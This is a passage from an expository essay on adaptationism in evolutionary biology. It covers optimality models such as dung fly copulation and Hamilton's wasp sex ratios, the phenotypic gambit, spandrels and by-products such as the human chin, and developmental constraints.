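With the real flies' fertilisation curve and search times, the model predicted that males would copulate for 42 minutes, and they copulated for about 36. This gap matters less than it seems because the peak is so flat. In the invented example, a male who stops at 36 minutes loses less than 1 per cent of his success rate, so selection against stopping early would be weak. But the flat peak also makes the agreement less impressive, because a male could stop anywhere between 30 and 55 minutes and lose only about 3 per cent.

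Differences between males provide better evidence. Small males transfer sperm more slowly, and they take longer to find and guard each female because they lose more fights. Both disadvantages lengthen the best copulation time, and small males do copulate for longer. At first, the model considerably overestimated copulation time for the very smallest males. It assumed that a male's sperm go straight into the female's storage organs and push out an equal amount of the sperm already there. Studies of female anatomy and isotope-labelled sperm then showed that the male puts sperm into an outer chamber, and that movements of the female's ducts carry it into storage. A simulation that used this mechanism and measured values came close to the observed times for males of all natural sizes.

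Males also copulate longer with larger females, which carry more eggs. The revised model matched both the size of this effect and the rate at which it grew. Males that displace a rival while the female is laying copulate longer when she has more eggs left, as the model predicted, but the predicted increase was a little too steep.

Copulation away from dung is a weaker test. If males meet virgin females equally often on and off the dung, matings elsewhere should be shorter, since the female will probably mate again before she lays. If some males specialise in searching elsewhere, their matings should probably be longer, because each female takes longer to find. In experiments, flies without dung copulated 10 per cent longer. That fits the second assumption, but shorter copulation would have fitted the first. The result would be a proper test only if researchers independently established which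 assumption is true.

### Fisher's sex ratio and Hamilton's

The best option often depends on what others in the population do. The classic case is Ronald Fisher's argument about the sex ratio, which Sober used against Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini. Parents who produce the rarer sex tend to have more grandchildren, and this advantage disappears only when males and females are equally common.

Fisher stated his conclusion in terms of the resources parents put into each sex, not the number of young. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, selection favours equal total investment in the two sexes, which means two daughters for every son. Equal investment is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can outdo it once nearly all parents follow it. It is not best for the population as a whole, which could grow faster with more females because a few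 males could fertilise many of them.

Equal numbers of males and females are weak evidence for Fisher's argument, because in mammals and birds the random segregation of sex chromosomes produces roughly equal numbers anyway. George Williams accepted that explanation at the Royal Society meeting. A better test would use animals that can adjust the sex of their offspring, in cases where the predicted proportion of males is not one half.

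W. D. Hamilton supplied both in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967). He noticed that Fisher's argument assumes a mother's sons compete for mates with males from the whole population. This assumption fails for many parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in or on other insects. The young mate where they hatch, and then the mated daughters fly off to lay elsewhere. A mother also controls the sex of each egg, because fertilised eggs become daughters and unfertilised eggs become sons.

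If only one mother lays on a patch, her sons can mate only with their sisters, so any sons beyond the few needed to fertilise them are wasted. If two mothers lay 100 eggs each, half of them sons, each mother has 50 daughters and her sons mate with 50 of the 100 daughters on the patch. Her daughters and her sons' mates then total 100. If one mother switches to 25 sons and 75 daughters, her sons are a third of the males and mate with about 42 of the 125 daughters, which raises her total to about 117. The other mother would also gain by switching, and when both produce 25 sons, neither can do better by changing.

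For *n* mothers, suppose that one produces a proportion *x* of sons while the others produce *r*. If every mother lays the same number of eggs, the first mother's success is proportional to

*(1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)r)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)]*

The first term counts her daughters. The second is her sons' share of the males multiplied by the number of females available. At the stable proportion, she gains nothing by a small change in *x* when *x* equals *r*. Setting the slope to zero there gives *(n + 1)r = (n − 1)(1 − r)*, and therefore

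*r = (n − 1) / 2n*

The predicted proportion of males is 0 for one mother, 0.25 for two and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches Fisher's one half as the number of mothers, *n*, grows. The prediction of zero means that a lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilise all her daughters.

The formula needs a small correction for wasps, because a son has one set of chromosomes, all from his mother, whereas a daughter has a set from each parent. When brothers mate with sisters, some of the father's genes are copies of the mother's own, which raises the genetic value of daughters to her relative to sons. The formula becomes *(n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)]*, which gives 0, 0.21 and 0.44 for the same three cases. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2013) writes that work on sex ratios helped biologists improve the theory of kin selection, which deals with selection on traits that affect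 relatives.

Measurements support much of this. John Werren reported in 1980 that lone females of the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* produced about 9 per cent sons. He also studied females that laid eggs on a fly pupa where another wasp had already laid. If the second female adds only a few eggs, most should be sons, because they will find plenty of the first female's daughters to mate with. If she adds many, a larger share should be daughters. The wasps adjusted their broods in this way.

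Biologists can often count the fig wasps that laid eggs in a fig, because females that enter one to lay usually die inside it. In 1985, Edward Allen Herre found that in Panamanian species the proportion of sons rose with the number of mothers. For a given number of mothers, the more inbred species had fewer sons, as the correction for wasps predicts. In a larger comparison in 1987, he found that wasps came closest to the predicted ratios in the situations their species met most often. Selection has had the most opportunity to act on behaviour in those situations, so the pattern of errors is some evidence for selection.

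Other departures from the predictions are harder to explain. Steven Orzack and colleagues bred lines of *Nasonia* from wild-caught wasps and found that the lines produced different sex ratios under the same conditions. If selection had brought every wasp to the best response, these inherited differences should not have existed. In laboratory experiments with wasps of the genus *Melittobia*, females produced very few sons no matter how many mothers shared a host, which contradicts Hamilton's formula.

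Jun Abe and colleagues proposed an answer in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps* (2021). *Melittobia* females that stay where they hatched lay their eggs alongside close relatives. Their sons compete with relatives' sons even when many mothers are present, so selection favours producing few sons however many mothers there are. Females that fly to a new host usually lay among unrelated females and should follow Hamilton's pattern of producing more sons when more mothers are present. In nature, the dispersing females did follow this pattern, and the females that stayed did not. The laboratory experiments had imitated the conditions of the females that stay.

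### What a test of an optimality model tests

Abe and his colleagues never questioned that the wasps' behaviour was the best available. They looked for a mistaken assumption about the wasps' circumstances and found one. Gould and Lewontin objected to this habit of replacing one adaptive explanation with another, but John Maynard Smith had already defended it in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that biologists take it for granted that selection optimises, and use optimality models to test particular assumptions about which options the animal has, what quantity selection maximises and how offspring inherit the trait.

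Maynard Smith later answered the complaint that adaptationists ignore the limits on what animals can evolve. *Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith and Wilkins 2006) reports his point that a biologist has to list the alternative traits before comparing them, and that such a list already describes the constraints on development. He granted that modellers may have thought too little about how to draw up the list.

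The method would be circular if biologists chose the options and payoffs to fit the behaviour they had observed and then presented the fit as evidence that selection optimises, since anyone can find some quantity that a 36-minute copulation maximises. But the dung fly researchers measured the fertilisation curve and the search times separately from the copulation times they were predicting. When the model failed for small males, anatomical and isotope studies supported the revision. Abe's revision led to a new prediction about wasps that had dispersed, which could have turned out false. In both cases, the new assumption had support beyond the misfit that prompted it.

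If, as in Maynard Smith's defence, every misfit counts against the assumed options or payoffs and never against optimisation, then a good fit cannot by itself show that selection usually optimises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the strong adaptationist, who responds to a discrepancy by building another model of selection, with the pluralist, who allows that it may be evidence against selection. Testing optimisation itself requires a rival model that includes drift or genetic limits, as Orzack and Sober have proposed.

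Even successful optimality models answer a narrower question than "why does this animal have this trait?" Rose Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* distinguishes why a trait evolved instead of other available variants from why it evolved instead of variants that were not available. An optimality model can answer only the first question, because the biologist leaves unavailable variants out at the start. Hamilton's formula, for example, may explain why a wasp produces one son for every three daughters instead of equal numbers, but not why wasps can choose the sex of each egg and mammals can't do so in the same way. Biologists disagree about whether limits on the available variants compete with selection as explanations or are the background conditions under which selection acts.

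### The phenotypic gambit

Parker's calculation includes a fertilisation curve and a search time, but no genes. It relies on the unstated assumption that if 42 minutes is best, males that copulate for 42 minutes will have sons that do the same. In 1984 Grafen called this assumption the phenotypic gambit. A phenotype is an organism's observable form and behaviour, as distinct from its genes, and a gambit is a chess opening that accepts a risk to gain an advantage. The biologist treats each strategy as if offspring inherited it unchanged, just as the hypothetical moths inherited their single copy of a gene.

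The main reason for the gambit is practical. As Birch notes, biologists still don't know which genes underlie most complex behaviour in most species, so without the gambit most work on the evolution of behaviour would stop. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, give a more theoretical reason, which is that traits such as feeding and the sex ratio affect reproduction so directly that modellers expect selection to overcome any genetic obstacle to the best form.

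Sickle-cell anaemia shows how the gambit can fail. People carry two copies of the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The ordinary allele is A and the sickle allele is S. People with two copies of S have severe anaemia. People with one copy of each are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria, which people with two copies of A lack. Where malaria is common, the three types have these relative fitnesses:

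- AA: *1 − s*
- AS: *1*
- SS: *1 − t*

Here *s* is the reduction in fitness from having no protection against malaria, and *t* is the reduction from anaemia. Two AS parents pass on their alleles at random, so on average only half of their children are AS, the fittest type, while a quarter are AA and a quarter are SS. A biologist who ignored the genes would wrongly predict that the population would come to consist entirely of people who are protected and not anaemic.

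To find out where selection stops, let *q* be the frequency of S and *p = 1 − q* the frequency of A, and suppose that people mate at random. A copy of A has another A as its partner with probability *p* and an S with probability *q*, so its average fitness is *p(1 − s) + q*, or *1 − ps*. By the same reasoning, the average fitness of a copy of S is *1 − qt*. While S is rare, nearly every copy is in a healthy, protected person, and S spreads. As it becomes common, more copies meet in people with anaemia. The two averages are equal when *ps = qt*, that is, when

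*q = s / (s + t)*

With *s* = 0.15 and *t* = 0.9, S settles at a frequency of one in seven. About a quarter of people (*2pq*, or 12 in 49) then have the fittest type, about 73 per cent are AA, and 2 per cent have the anaemia. Selection returns S to this frequency whenever it becomes rarer or more common.

The population's average fitness is about 0.87 here, and with only these two alleles and random mating it can't go higher. Selection has maximised the average in this simple model, even though three-quarters of individuals have a less than optimal phenotype. Birch therefore distinguishes claims about average fitness from claims about individuals. When several genes interact, selection may not maximise even the average. In 1964 P. A. P. Moran built a model with two genes in which selection alone lowers average fitness and evolution stops well away from any peak in it. A combination of genes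 that works well in a parent breaks up when the parent reproduces, and the genes may do badly in new combinations.

Defenders of maximisation have often appealed to Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates one part of the change in average fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the variation due to the separate effects of alleles. A variance can't be negative, so that part of the change can't be either. But the theorem keeps each allele's average effect fixed at its present value, while selection can change those effects as it changes allele frequencies. Birch compares selection to someone pushing a population uphill with one hand and reshaping the hill with the other. In the sickle-cell case, a copy of S does worse as S becomes common.

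Grafen has tried to support the gambit by proving formal links between gene frequencies and optimal phenotypes in models without mutation. The sickle-cell case does not contradict these links, but only because his definition of equilibrium excludes it. Selection still favours the protected phenotype there, even though the allele frequencies have stopped changing. On the same definition, a population in which everyone is AS is at equilibrium, although half of their children would not be AS. Grafen conceded, in a passage that Birch quotes, that this seems to contain "an element of evasion".

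### Short-term and long-term evolution

The geneticists Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman reply differently to cases like this one. In a 1997 note with Aviv Bergman, they distinguish short-term evolution, in which selection changes the frequencies of a fixed set of genotypes, from long-term evolution, in which mutations keep adding new ones. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable only in the short term. Suppose a mutation produces an allele that protects against malaria and never causes anaemia, whichever allele it is paired with. Its carriers have a fitness of 1 in a population whose average is about 0.87, so the new allele increases by roughly 15 per cent per generation while it is rare. Eventually everyone could have the phenotype that the gambit predicted.

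Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before reaching a final one. The positions of the temporary stops depend on the details of the population's genes, while the final stop depends mainly on which phenotypes do best. At the final stop, no individual could do better with another feasible phenotype, given what the others are doing. Fisher's and Hamilton's sex ratios are stable in the same way, so the argument also covers cases where average fitness is not at a maximum.

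The argument describes the final stop but does not show that populations usually reach it, which requires suitable mutations and lasting conditions. Eshel and Feldman (2001) accept this in *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection*. Birch quotes them as saying that selection on the trait has to stay the same throughout the slow succession of genetic changes, and that a population that has just colonised a new niche will probably be at a short-term equilibrium.

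Another haemoglobin allele, C, shows how much can depend on the mutation. In Burkina Faso, David Modiano and colleagues reported in 2001 that people with two copies of C had 93 per cent less risk of malarial illness, and two copies cause only mild anaemia. But one copy reduced the risk by only 29 per cent, and when an allele is rare, almost all its carriers have just one copy. People with one C and one S also have a form of sickle-cell disease. C is close to the allele required by the long-term argument, but it has little advantage when it is rare and is at a disadvantage where S is common.

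Hannah Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that the way genes map onto phenotypes can change the course of evolution qualitatively, not just slow its progress towards the right answer. When this happens, a biologist who looks only at phenotypes can neither predict nor explain the change. Rubin concludes that phenotypic and genetic models are not robustly guaranteed to agree, even in the long term.

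Defenders of the approach now tend to claim less for it. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, defend the maximisation of inclusive fitness as an approximation that helps biologists understand design. Inclusive fitness takes account of an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own. Levin and Grafen do not dispute that other quantities accurately predict changes in gene frequency in a wider range of models. Birch goes further and treats optimality models mainly as a source of good hypotheses. On his view, even a true hypothesis is not knowledge until biologists know that the trait's genetics allowed selection to produce it.

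This standard seems too strict for the best cases. Fig wasps have more sons as the number of mothers rises, and fewer sons in more inbred species. That would be a remarkable coincidence if their populations were stuck at a genetic equilibrium far from the best phenotype. Such a detailed match is evidence that genetics has not kept the wasps far from the predicted result, even when nobody has identified the genes. A single approximate match, such as 36 minutes against 42, is much weaker evidence, and for most traits biologists have no stronger evidence than that.

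## By-products and spandrels

An optimality model requires a trait that could have been different while the rest of the animal stayed much the same. A dung fly, for instance, could have copulated for 20 minutes or for 80. Some features may not meet this condition because they exist only as by-products of something else that selection favoured. Calculating the best form for such a by-product would not explain why the animal has it. Gould and Lewontin's model for these features was the spandrel, which results from how the parts of a structure fit together.

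### The argument from St Mark's

Their argument about the church in Venice has six steps:

1. A round dome on four rounded arches leaves four tapering triangular spaces between the arches and the dome.
2. The builders wanted a dome on arches for reasons that had nothing to do with the mosaics in those spaces.
3. The spaces would therefore have existed even if nobody had decorated them.
4. The mosaics still fit so well that the spaces look made for them. In each one an evangelist sits in the broad upper part, and below him a man representing a biblical river pours water into the narrow tip.
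5. A good fit between a space and its use therefore doesn't show that the space exists for that use.
6. Organisms also have parts that follow from the arrangement of other parts, so a good fit between a part and its use doesn't show that selection produced the part for that use.

Gould and Lewontin gave a second example from King's College Chapel in Cambridge. Its fan vaults leave a row of gaps along the middle of the ceiling, which the builders filled with Tudor roses and portcullises. Nobody thinks the vaults exist to display the roses. One such building is enough to establish the fifth step, but the sixth step needs biological evidence because it is a claim about organisms.

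In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the second and third steps. A dome can also rest on brackets, or on squinches, which are small arches across the corners of a square. Dennett argued that the builders chose smooth triangles over these alternatives because the triangles made good surfaces for religious pictures, and that the mosaics therefore do explain the triangles.

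Robert Mark, a historian of structural engineering, had a different objection. The triangles are properly called pendentives. Strictly, a spandrel is the space between an arch and the rectangular frame around it, and it has no important structural role. Pendentives carry the weight of the dome to the columns, and heavy masonry behind each one stops the dome from pushing the columns outwards. Steadman's *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* describes both objections and adds that Dennett was wrong about the alternatives, because brackets and squinches would have worked only for much smaller domes.

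These objections undermine each other. If a dome this large needs pendentives to hold it up, the builders did not choose them for the sake of the pictures, and the mosaics are still a secondary use of surfaces that had to be there anyway. Mark refutes only the impression that the triangles merely fill space.

In a 1997 reply, Gould widened "spandrel" to mean any space left over by a decision about something else. He classed pendentives as three-dimensional spandrels in an illustration that Clark and York (2005) reprint. He also made his claim more exact by identifying the by-products as the pendentives' number and shape. Whatever load the pendentives bear, there have to be four of them, and they have to be roughly triangular, because they connect a round dome to four arches.

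This reply works, but it narrows the claim. The builders may have carefully designed the thickness of each pendentive, so only some aspects of a pendentive are by-products. Even these are unavoidable only once someone has decided to put a dome on four arches. Dennett's squinch example fails, but his general point still holds that anyone who calls a feature unavoidable has to say which other designs were possible. Even if Gould and Lewontin had been wrong about every detail of St Mark's, the Tudor roses would still support the fifth step, and the sixth would still depend on facts about organisms.

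Gould's 1997 paper gives a good biological example of a spandrel. A snail that grows by winding a tube around an axis leaves a hollow along the axis, called the umbilicus. A few species brood their eggs in it, but many more have the hollow and don't use it this way. The brooders also occupy only a few late branches of the snails' family tree, so brooding can't be why snails first had the hollow.

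### Why selection on one trait moves another

Genes and growth link the parts of a body, as geometry links the parts of a building. One gene may affect two parts, and one growth process may enlarge several parts at once. If selection favours animals in which one part is large, their offspring will tend to inherit larger versions of the linked parts too. Biologists call the change in the linked parts a correlated response.

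The geneticist Russell Lande analysed such responses in 1979, the year of the spandrels paper, with what biologists now call the multivariate breeder's equation:

*Δz = Gβ*

Here *Δz* lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation. The selection gradients, *β*, state how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the other traits stay the same. *G* is a table of heritable variation. It contains the genetic variance of each trait and, for each pair of traits, a covariance that measures how far the genes that raise one also tend to raise the other. For two traits the equation becomes

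*Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂*

*Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂*

Suppose the traits are body size and brain size, measured in units that give each a genetic variance of 1, and that their genetic covariance is 0.6. Selection favours larger bodies with a gradient of 0.5, while brain size has no effect on fitness. Body size then rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Brain size also rises, by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because it covaries with body size.

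Gould and Lewontin also report that Lande used Douglas Falconer's breeding experiments on mice to show that selection on body size alone makes brain size rise as roughly the 0.35 power of body size. Doubling the body therefore enlarges the brain by about 27 per cent. Among adults of a single warm-blooded species, the power is similar, between 0.2 and 0.4. Gould had once tried to find an adaptive explanation for this relationship, but he and Lewontin now thought it probably didn't need one. They still attributed the higher power between species, 0.66, to selection, because it recurs so regularly in all the major groups of vertebrates.

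Selection can also oppose a correlated response. If larger brains reduced fitness enough to give brain size a selection gradient of −0.3, brain size would change by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and body size would rise by only 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. A by-product that has lasted for millions of years therefore probably either does little harm to fitness or is very tightly linked to something useful.

Biologists can rearrange the equation as *β = G⁻¹Δz* to infer past selection from the changes it produced. Changes of 0.5 and 0.3 yield the original gradients of 0.5 and 0. The inference depends on an accurate estimate of *G*. If a biologist underestimated the covariance as 0.4, the same changes would imply gradients of about 0.45 and 0.12, and brain size would wrongly appear to have been under selection.

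The human brain itself may be a by-product in this sense. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* discusses a mathematical model in which the brain sizes of six hominin species result from direct selection for ovarian follicles that are ready to ovulate. Larger brains raise fitness early in the simulated history and slightly lower it later, so a by-product can be useful. The model shows that larger brains can evolve without direct selection for them, but it doesn't rule out that such selection occurred. Gould took the more usual view that selection made the brain large. He used "spandrels" for the thousands of things the brain can do that had nothing to do with why it grew.

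### What counts as one trait

Before using the equation, a biologist has to decide what the traits are. DiFrisco and Ramsey (2023), in *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation*, compare two ways of deciding. One, the functional approach, counts as a trait whatever makes a difference to selection. Most traits may then be adaptations because of how the biologist picked them. DiFrisco and Ramsey find this problem in Reeve and Sherman's defence of adaptationism, which compares an animal's features with those of mutants. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so nearly every existing feature does better than its mutant alternatives.

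A structural approach instead identifies traits by how bodies produce variation. Lewontin's version requires a trait to be quasi-independent, meaning that it can vary without much change in other features. In the example above, body size accounts for 36 per cent of the genetic variance in brain size, which leaves 64 per cent that selection could use to change brain size independently of body size. Quasi-independence is therefore a matter of degree, and any threshold for counting something as a trait looks arbitrary.

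In 1992 K. E. Weber selected flies for the shape of a wing region less than 0.2 millimetres across. The region changed, and most of the change stayed within it. A single wing therefore contains a huge number of overlapping patches that could count as traits under selection. DiFrisco and Ramsey conclude that nobody can yet test the claim that most traits are adaptations, because nobody can count traits. Biologists can still test claims about a particular trait if they define it in advance.

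Anyone who claims that most traits are by-products faces the same difficulty. Weber's result is also awkward for Gould and Lewontin, who stressed how tightly growth binds an organism's parts together. At least in fly wings, selection can reshape one tiny part and barely change the parts next to it.

### The human chin

Lewontin traced the chin to two growing regions of the jaw and wrote that "in an evolutionary sense the chin does not exist". Meneganzin, Ramsey and DiFrisco (2024), in *What is a trait?*, take him to mean that the bone is real but doesn't vary as a unit of its own. After the first milk teeth appear, the body removes bone from the front of the tooth-bearing region, leaving the base of the jaw jutting out.

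Researchers describe the chin as a bony bulge, as a raised upside-down T on the front of the jaw, or as the angle of the jaw's front surface. Their choice of description affects the evolutionary history they have to explain. Some Neanderthals have a slight bulge, and one anatomist attributed a chin to elephants. Jeffrey Schwartz and Ian Tattersall, who proposed the T, find it only in modern humans. The angle began to change much earlier, in *Australopithecus*. Meneganzin and her colleagues argue that a feature is a genuine trait only if it can vary as a unit, partly independently of the parts around it.

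None of the proposed uses of the chin has strong support. One idea is that it strengthens the jaw for chewing. Some studies found less strain at the front of jaws with chins, but the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *What the heck are chins for?*, cites a comparison of human and Neanderthal jaws in which a chin made no difference to resistance to bending. Extending the jaw forward also increases the strain when its two sides spread like a wishbone. Another idea links the chin to speech, but children learn to speak with mouths much smaller than an adult's. A third is that people prefer mates with prominent chins. Men's chins are broader on average, but chin shape varies between regions, which counts against a universal preference. Even if people did prefer one chin shape, that wouldn't explain why both sexes have chins.

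Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) tested the by-product idea most directly in *Is the human chin a spandrel?*. They measured 46 distances on the skulls and lower jaws of 532 adults from 15 species and subspecies of living apes, including humans, and used a family tree to estimate the same distances in their ancestors. They first tested whether genetic drift could explain the changes. Under drift alone, their measure of total change should average 46. On the branch from the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to modern humans, it was about 120, far too high for drift alone.

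They then ran Lande's equation backwards, using the variation measured in skulls in place of the unknown genetic variation. Nine of the distances describe the front of the jaw around the chin. Three of these had changed as direct selection for a chin would predict, three showed no significant selection, and three had shrunk even though selection favoured an increase. The equation allows this last result. In the earlier example, gradients of −0.5 on body size and 0.1 on brain size would shrink the brain by 0.2.

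The researchers concluded that the chin evolved largely as a by-product of selection for smaller front teeth and of skull changes connected with upright walking. In University at Buffalo's *Keep your chin up* (2026), von Cramon-Taubadel said, "The chin is likely a byproduct, not an adaptation."

The count of six distances to three is less decisive than it sounds. All nine distances also exist in other apes, and von Cramon-Taubadel and colleagues acknowledge that measurements specific to the human chin would describe it better. They used no fossils, so they treated millions of years of evolution as a single step. The chin appeared late, and selection for it might not show up in the total change. When a distance shrank despite selection against shrinking, the shrinking was a by-product, but the distance still affected fitness.

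A better argument for their conclusion uses two of the distances that were under direct selection, the length of the tooth-bearing region and the height of the jaw's front, which together determine the angle of the front surface. If selection for smaller teeth shortened the tooth-bearing region while the base stayed in place, the front of the jaw would become more upright without any selection for a chin.

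Work on fetuses complicates this account. According to Hawks, the chin's T shape appears as early as the eleventh week of pregnancy. Studies led by Michael Coquerelle suggest that the lower edge of the jaw has to grow faster than the upper edge to keep the fetus's airway open, because the human spine and neck crowd the throat. Hawks counts this as evidence that the chin is a by-product. But if fetuses with slower-growing jaw bases died more often, selection would have favoured faster growth because it kept the airway open. The growth pattern would then be an adaptation in the fetus, and the adult chin would be its by-product.

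### Tyrannosaur forelimbs

Gould and Lewontin accepted that *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny forelimbs for something. But they argued that a use for the short limbs might not explain why they had shrunk from the longer limbs of its ancestors. They suspected that the forelimbs shrank because their growth was linked to that of the head and hind legs, which had become larger.

Later measurements partly support them. In 2019 José Palma Liberona and colleagues compared limb lengths across theropods, the mostly two-legged group that includes *Tyrannosaurus*, and allowed for how closely the species were related. Larger species generally had relatively shorter forelimbs, but in some groups forelimb length increased almost in proportion to body size. *Deinocheirus*, which was nearly as long as *Tyrannosaurus*, had arms about 2.4 metres long, so great size alone did not make a theropod's arms tiny.

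A large head may be the more important factor in the short arms of *Tyrannosaurus*. In 2022 Juan Canale and colleagues described *Meraxes*, a giant predator from Argentina that also had a huge skull and short arms but was not closely related to *Tyrannosaurus*. The same combination in two separate lineages fits a link in growth between the head and the arms, but it fits selection equally well, because a hunter that seizes prey with its jaws has less use for arms. The palaeontologist Kevin Padian has proposed another advantage, that short arms were safer from accidental bites when several tyrannosaurs fed on one carcass.

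To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether, within a species, individuals with relatively large heads also tended to have short arms. Too few skeletons have complete forelimbs to give a convincing answer. Gould and Lewontin's explanation therefore remains possible, but it is no better supported than the adaptive explanations.

### Female orgasm

In *The Evolution of Human Sexuality* (1979), the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed that women have orgasms for much the same reason that men have nipples. The penis and the clitoris develop from the same embryonic tissue. Selection favours orgasm in men because it accompanies ejaculation, and Symons argued that women can have orgasms because they share this early development.

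In *The Case of the Female Orgasm* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd defended the view that female orgasm is a by-product, after examining 20 adaptive explanations and finding none of them well supported. Many of these explanations held that orgasm during intercourse strengthens the bond between partners or helps conception. Lloyd reviewed surveys and found that only about a quarter of women reliably have orgasms during intercourse, which is surprising if selection favoured orgasm for either purpose.

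Brendan Zietsch and Pekka Santtila tested the by-product account in 2011 with a large sample of twins and siblings. They reasoned that if women's orgasms depend on selection in men, genes that affect orgasm in one sex should also affect it in the other, so the covariance between the male and female traits in Lande's equation should be positive. They found inherited differences within each sex but no correlation between brothers and sisters.

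Lloyd and two colleagues replied that the study had compared different traits in men and women. The study also relied on a covariance, which measures differences between people living now. The genes that make orgasm easier for some women than for others need not be the genes that give both sexes the capacity. The result counts against a close genetic link today, but it is much weaker evidence about the origin of the capacity.

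In 2016 the biologists Mihaela Pavlicev and Günter Wagner proposed instead that women's orgasm descends from a reflex found in rabbits and cats, in which mating sets off a surge of hormones that makes the female ovulate. They argued that the reflex lost this role when the ancestors of humans began to ovulate without mating. In 2019 they and their colleagues gave rabbits fluoxetine, an antidepressant that makes orgasm harder for many women. The treated rabbits had about 30 per cent fewer ovulations after mating. The drug had no significant effect when a hormone injection triggered ovulation directly, which suggests that it acted on the reflex and not on the ovaries.

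The fluoxetine result is evidence that the two responses share some chemistry, though the drug affects many processes in the body. If Pavlicev and Wagner are right, Symons was wrong about the origin of women's orgasm, because the reflex first evolved as an adaptation in females. Symons could still be right about why it persists. Once ovulation no longer depended on the reflex, the development women share with men may have been enough to preserve it.

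### How often unselected abilities arise

Individual cases can't show how common by-products are. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Aditya Barve and Andreas Wagner (2013) chose metabolism as a system in which they could count them. A cell must build its components from a carbon source, such as glucose, through a network of chemical reactions. Barve and Wagner described each possible network by listing which of more than 5,000 known reactions it contained.

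They started with the metabolic network of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and generated 500 networks by having a computer swap reactions in and out at random, as long as the network could still sustain life on glucose. They then calculated whether each network could make all 63 essential components when one of 49 other carbon sources replaced the glucose.

Ninety-six per cent of the networks could live on at least one carbon source that the simulation had never required them to use. The average was 4.86 additional sources, and more than a third of the networks could live on six or more. Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure with each of the other sources as the required one. Networks that had to live on acetate could use 9.75 others on average, but those that had to live on adenosine could use only 0.27. Larger networks could use more additional sources. The additional sources were often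 chemically similar to the required one.

In a similar laboratory case, researchers bred the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* to grow better on the sugar xylose, and the new strains could also use arabinose, a sugar their ancestors could not use.

In a Santa Fe Institute announcement, Wagner said that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold". His figures establish a weaker claim, that selection for one ability can routinely bring others with it. They compare one required ability with all the unrequired ones on a list of 50 carbon sources, so the ratio depends on the list, as any count of traits does. An ability to live on a food that the organism never encounters is also only a potential exaptation. Barve and Wagner also assumed that every cell could take in every nutrient, and they note that unrequired abilities would be rarer otherwise. Researchers outside the project told Quanta Magazine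 (2013) that the work was a first step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes, at least in metabolism.

### Evidence for a by-product

Failing to find a use for a feature does not show that it is a by-product, since the use may be hard to observe or may have disappeared. George Williams called adaptation "a special and onerous concept", as *The Elephant and the Spandrel* recalls, and wanted biologists to demonstrate it before using the word. The same standard should apply to by-products. An intricate structure does not prove that a feature is an adaptation. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* gives the example of the heart's thumping, which has an intricate structure and can be used to predict the heart's activity.

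The best evidence that two traits are linked is experimental. If breeders select for one trait and the other also changes, as brain size did when mice were bred for body size, the two are linked. The size of the change matters too. In the worked example, selection on body size accounts for a rise of 0.3 in brain size. If brain size had risen by 0.5, the link would leave 0.2 unexplained, and direct selection on brain size would be a plausible cause. The evidence is stronger if researchers also identify the gene or growth process that connects the traits and show that changing it alters both.

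For extinct animals and slow breeders, biologists must rely on comparisons. A feature that is older or much more widespread than its use, like the snail's umbilicus, did not arise for that use. Gould and Lewontin report that other comparisons led the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher to think that a pattern of angled lines, which recurs in the ribs, colours and minerals of mollusc shells, is mostly non-adaptive. Some clams with the coloured pattern live buried in sediment or have an opaque layer covering the shell, so no animal can see it. In other cases the pattern appears only in occasional abnormal individuals, or varies a great deal from shell to shell.

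The pattern varies much less in species that use it, such as one that lives on the branches of hydrozoans (small colonial animals) and uses its markings as camouflage. In the heart cockle, *Corculum cardissa*, the same kind of pattern forms translucent windows in an otherwise opaque shell. Algae live beneath the windows, in partnership with the clam. Selection may well have refined the windows to let light through to the algae, but this use can't explain why so many other molluscs have the pattern.

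## Constraints on what can evolve

The angled lines that Adolf Seilacher described probably recur on so many mollusc shells because shell growth produces them easily. Growth can also make a form difficult or impossible to produce, and selection can't favour a form that no mutant ever has, however useful it would be. Gould and Lewontin believed that such restrictions matter more than selection in explaining body plans. To test that belief, biologists have to find out which forms bodies can produce, as well as which forms survive.

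### Kinds of constraint

In 1985 John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a limit or bias on the variants an organism can produce, caused by the way its development works. A limit rules a form out, while a bias only makes it rarer. Amundson (1994), in *Two Concepts of Constraint*, calls theirs the standard definition.

Some constraints come from the physical properties of materials. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its proportions, it weighs eight times as much, but its leg bones have only four times the cross-sectional area. Each square centimetre of bone then carries twice the load. No mutation can change this relationship, so a very large animal needs thicker legs or a different posture.

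Other constraints come from ancestry. All four-limbed vertebrates, from frogs to bats, inherited a limb with one bone in its upper part, and none has evolved two bones there. Constraints of ancestry and development overlap, because a species inherits its ancestors' way of developing. Biologists usually detect ancestral constraints by comparing lineages and developmental constraints by experimenting on embryos.

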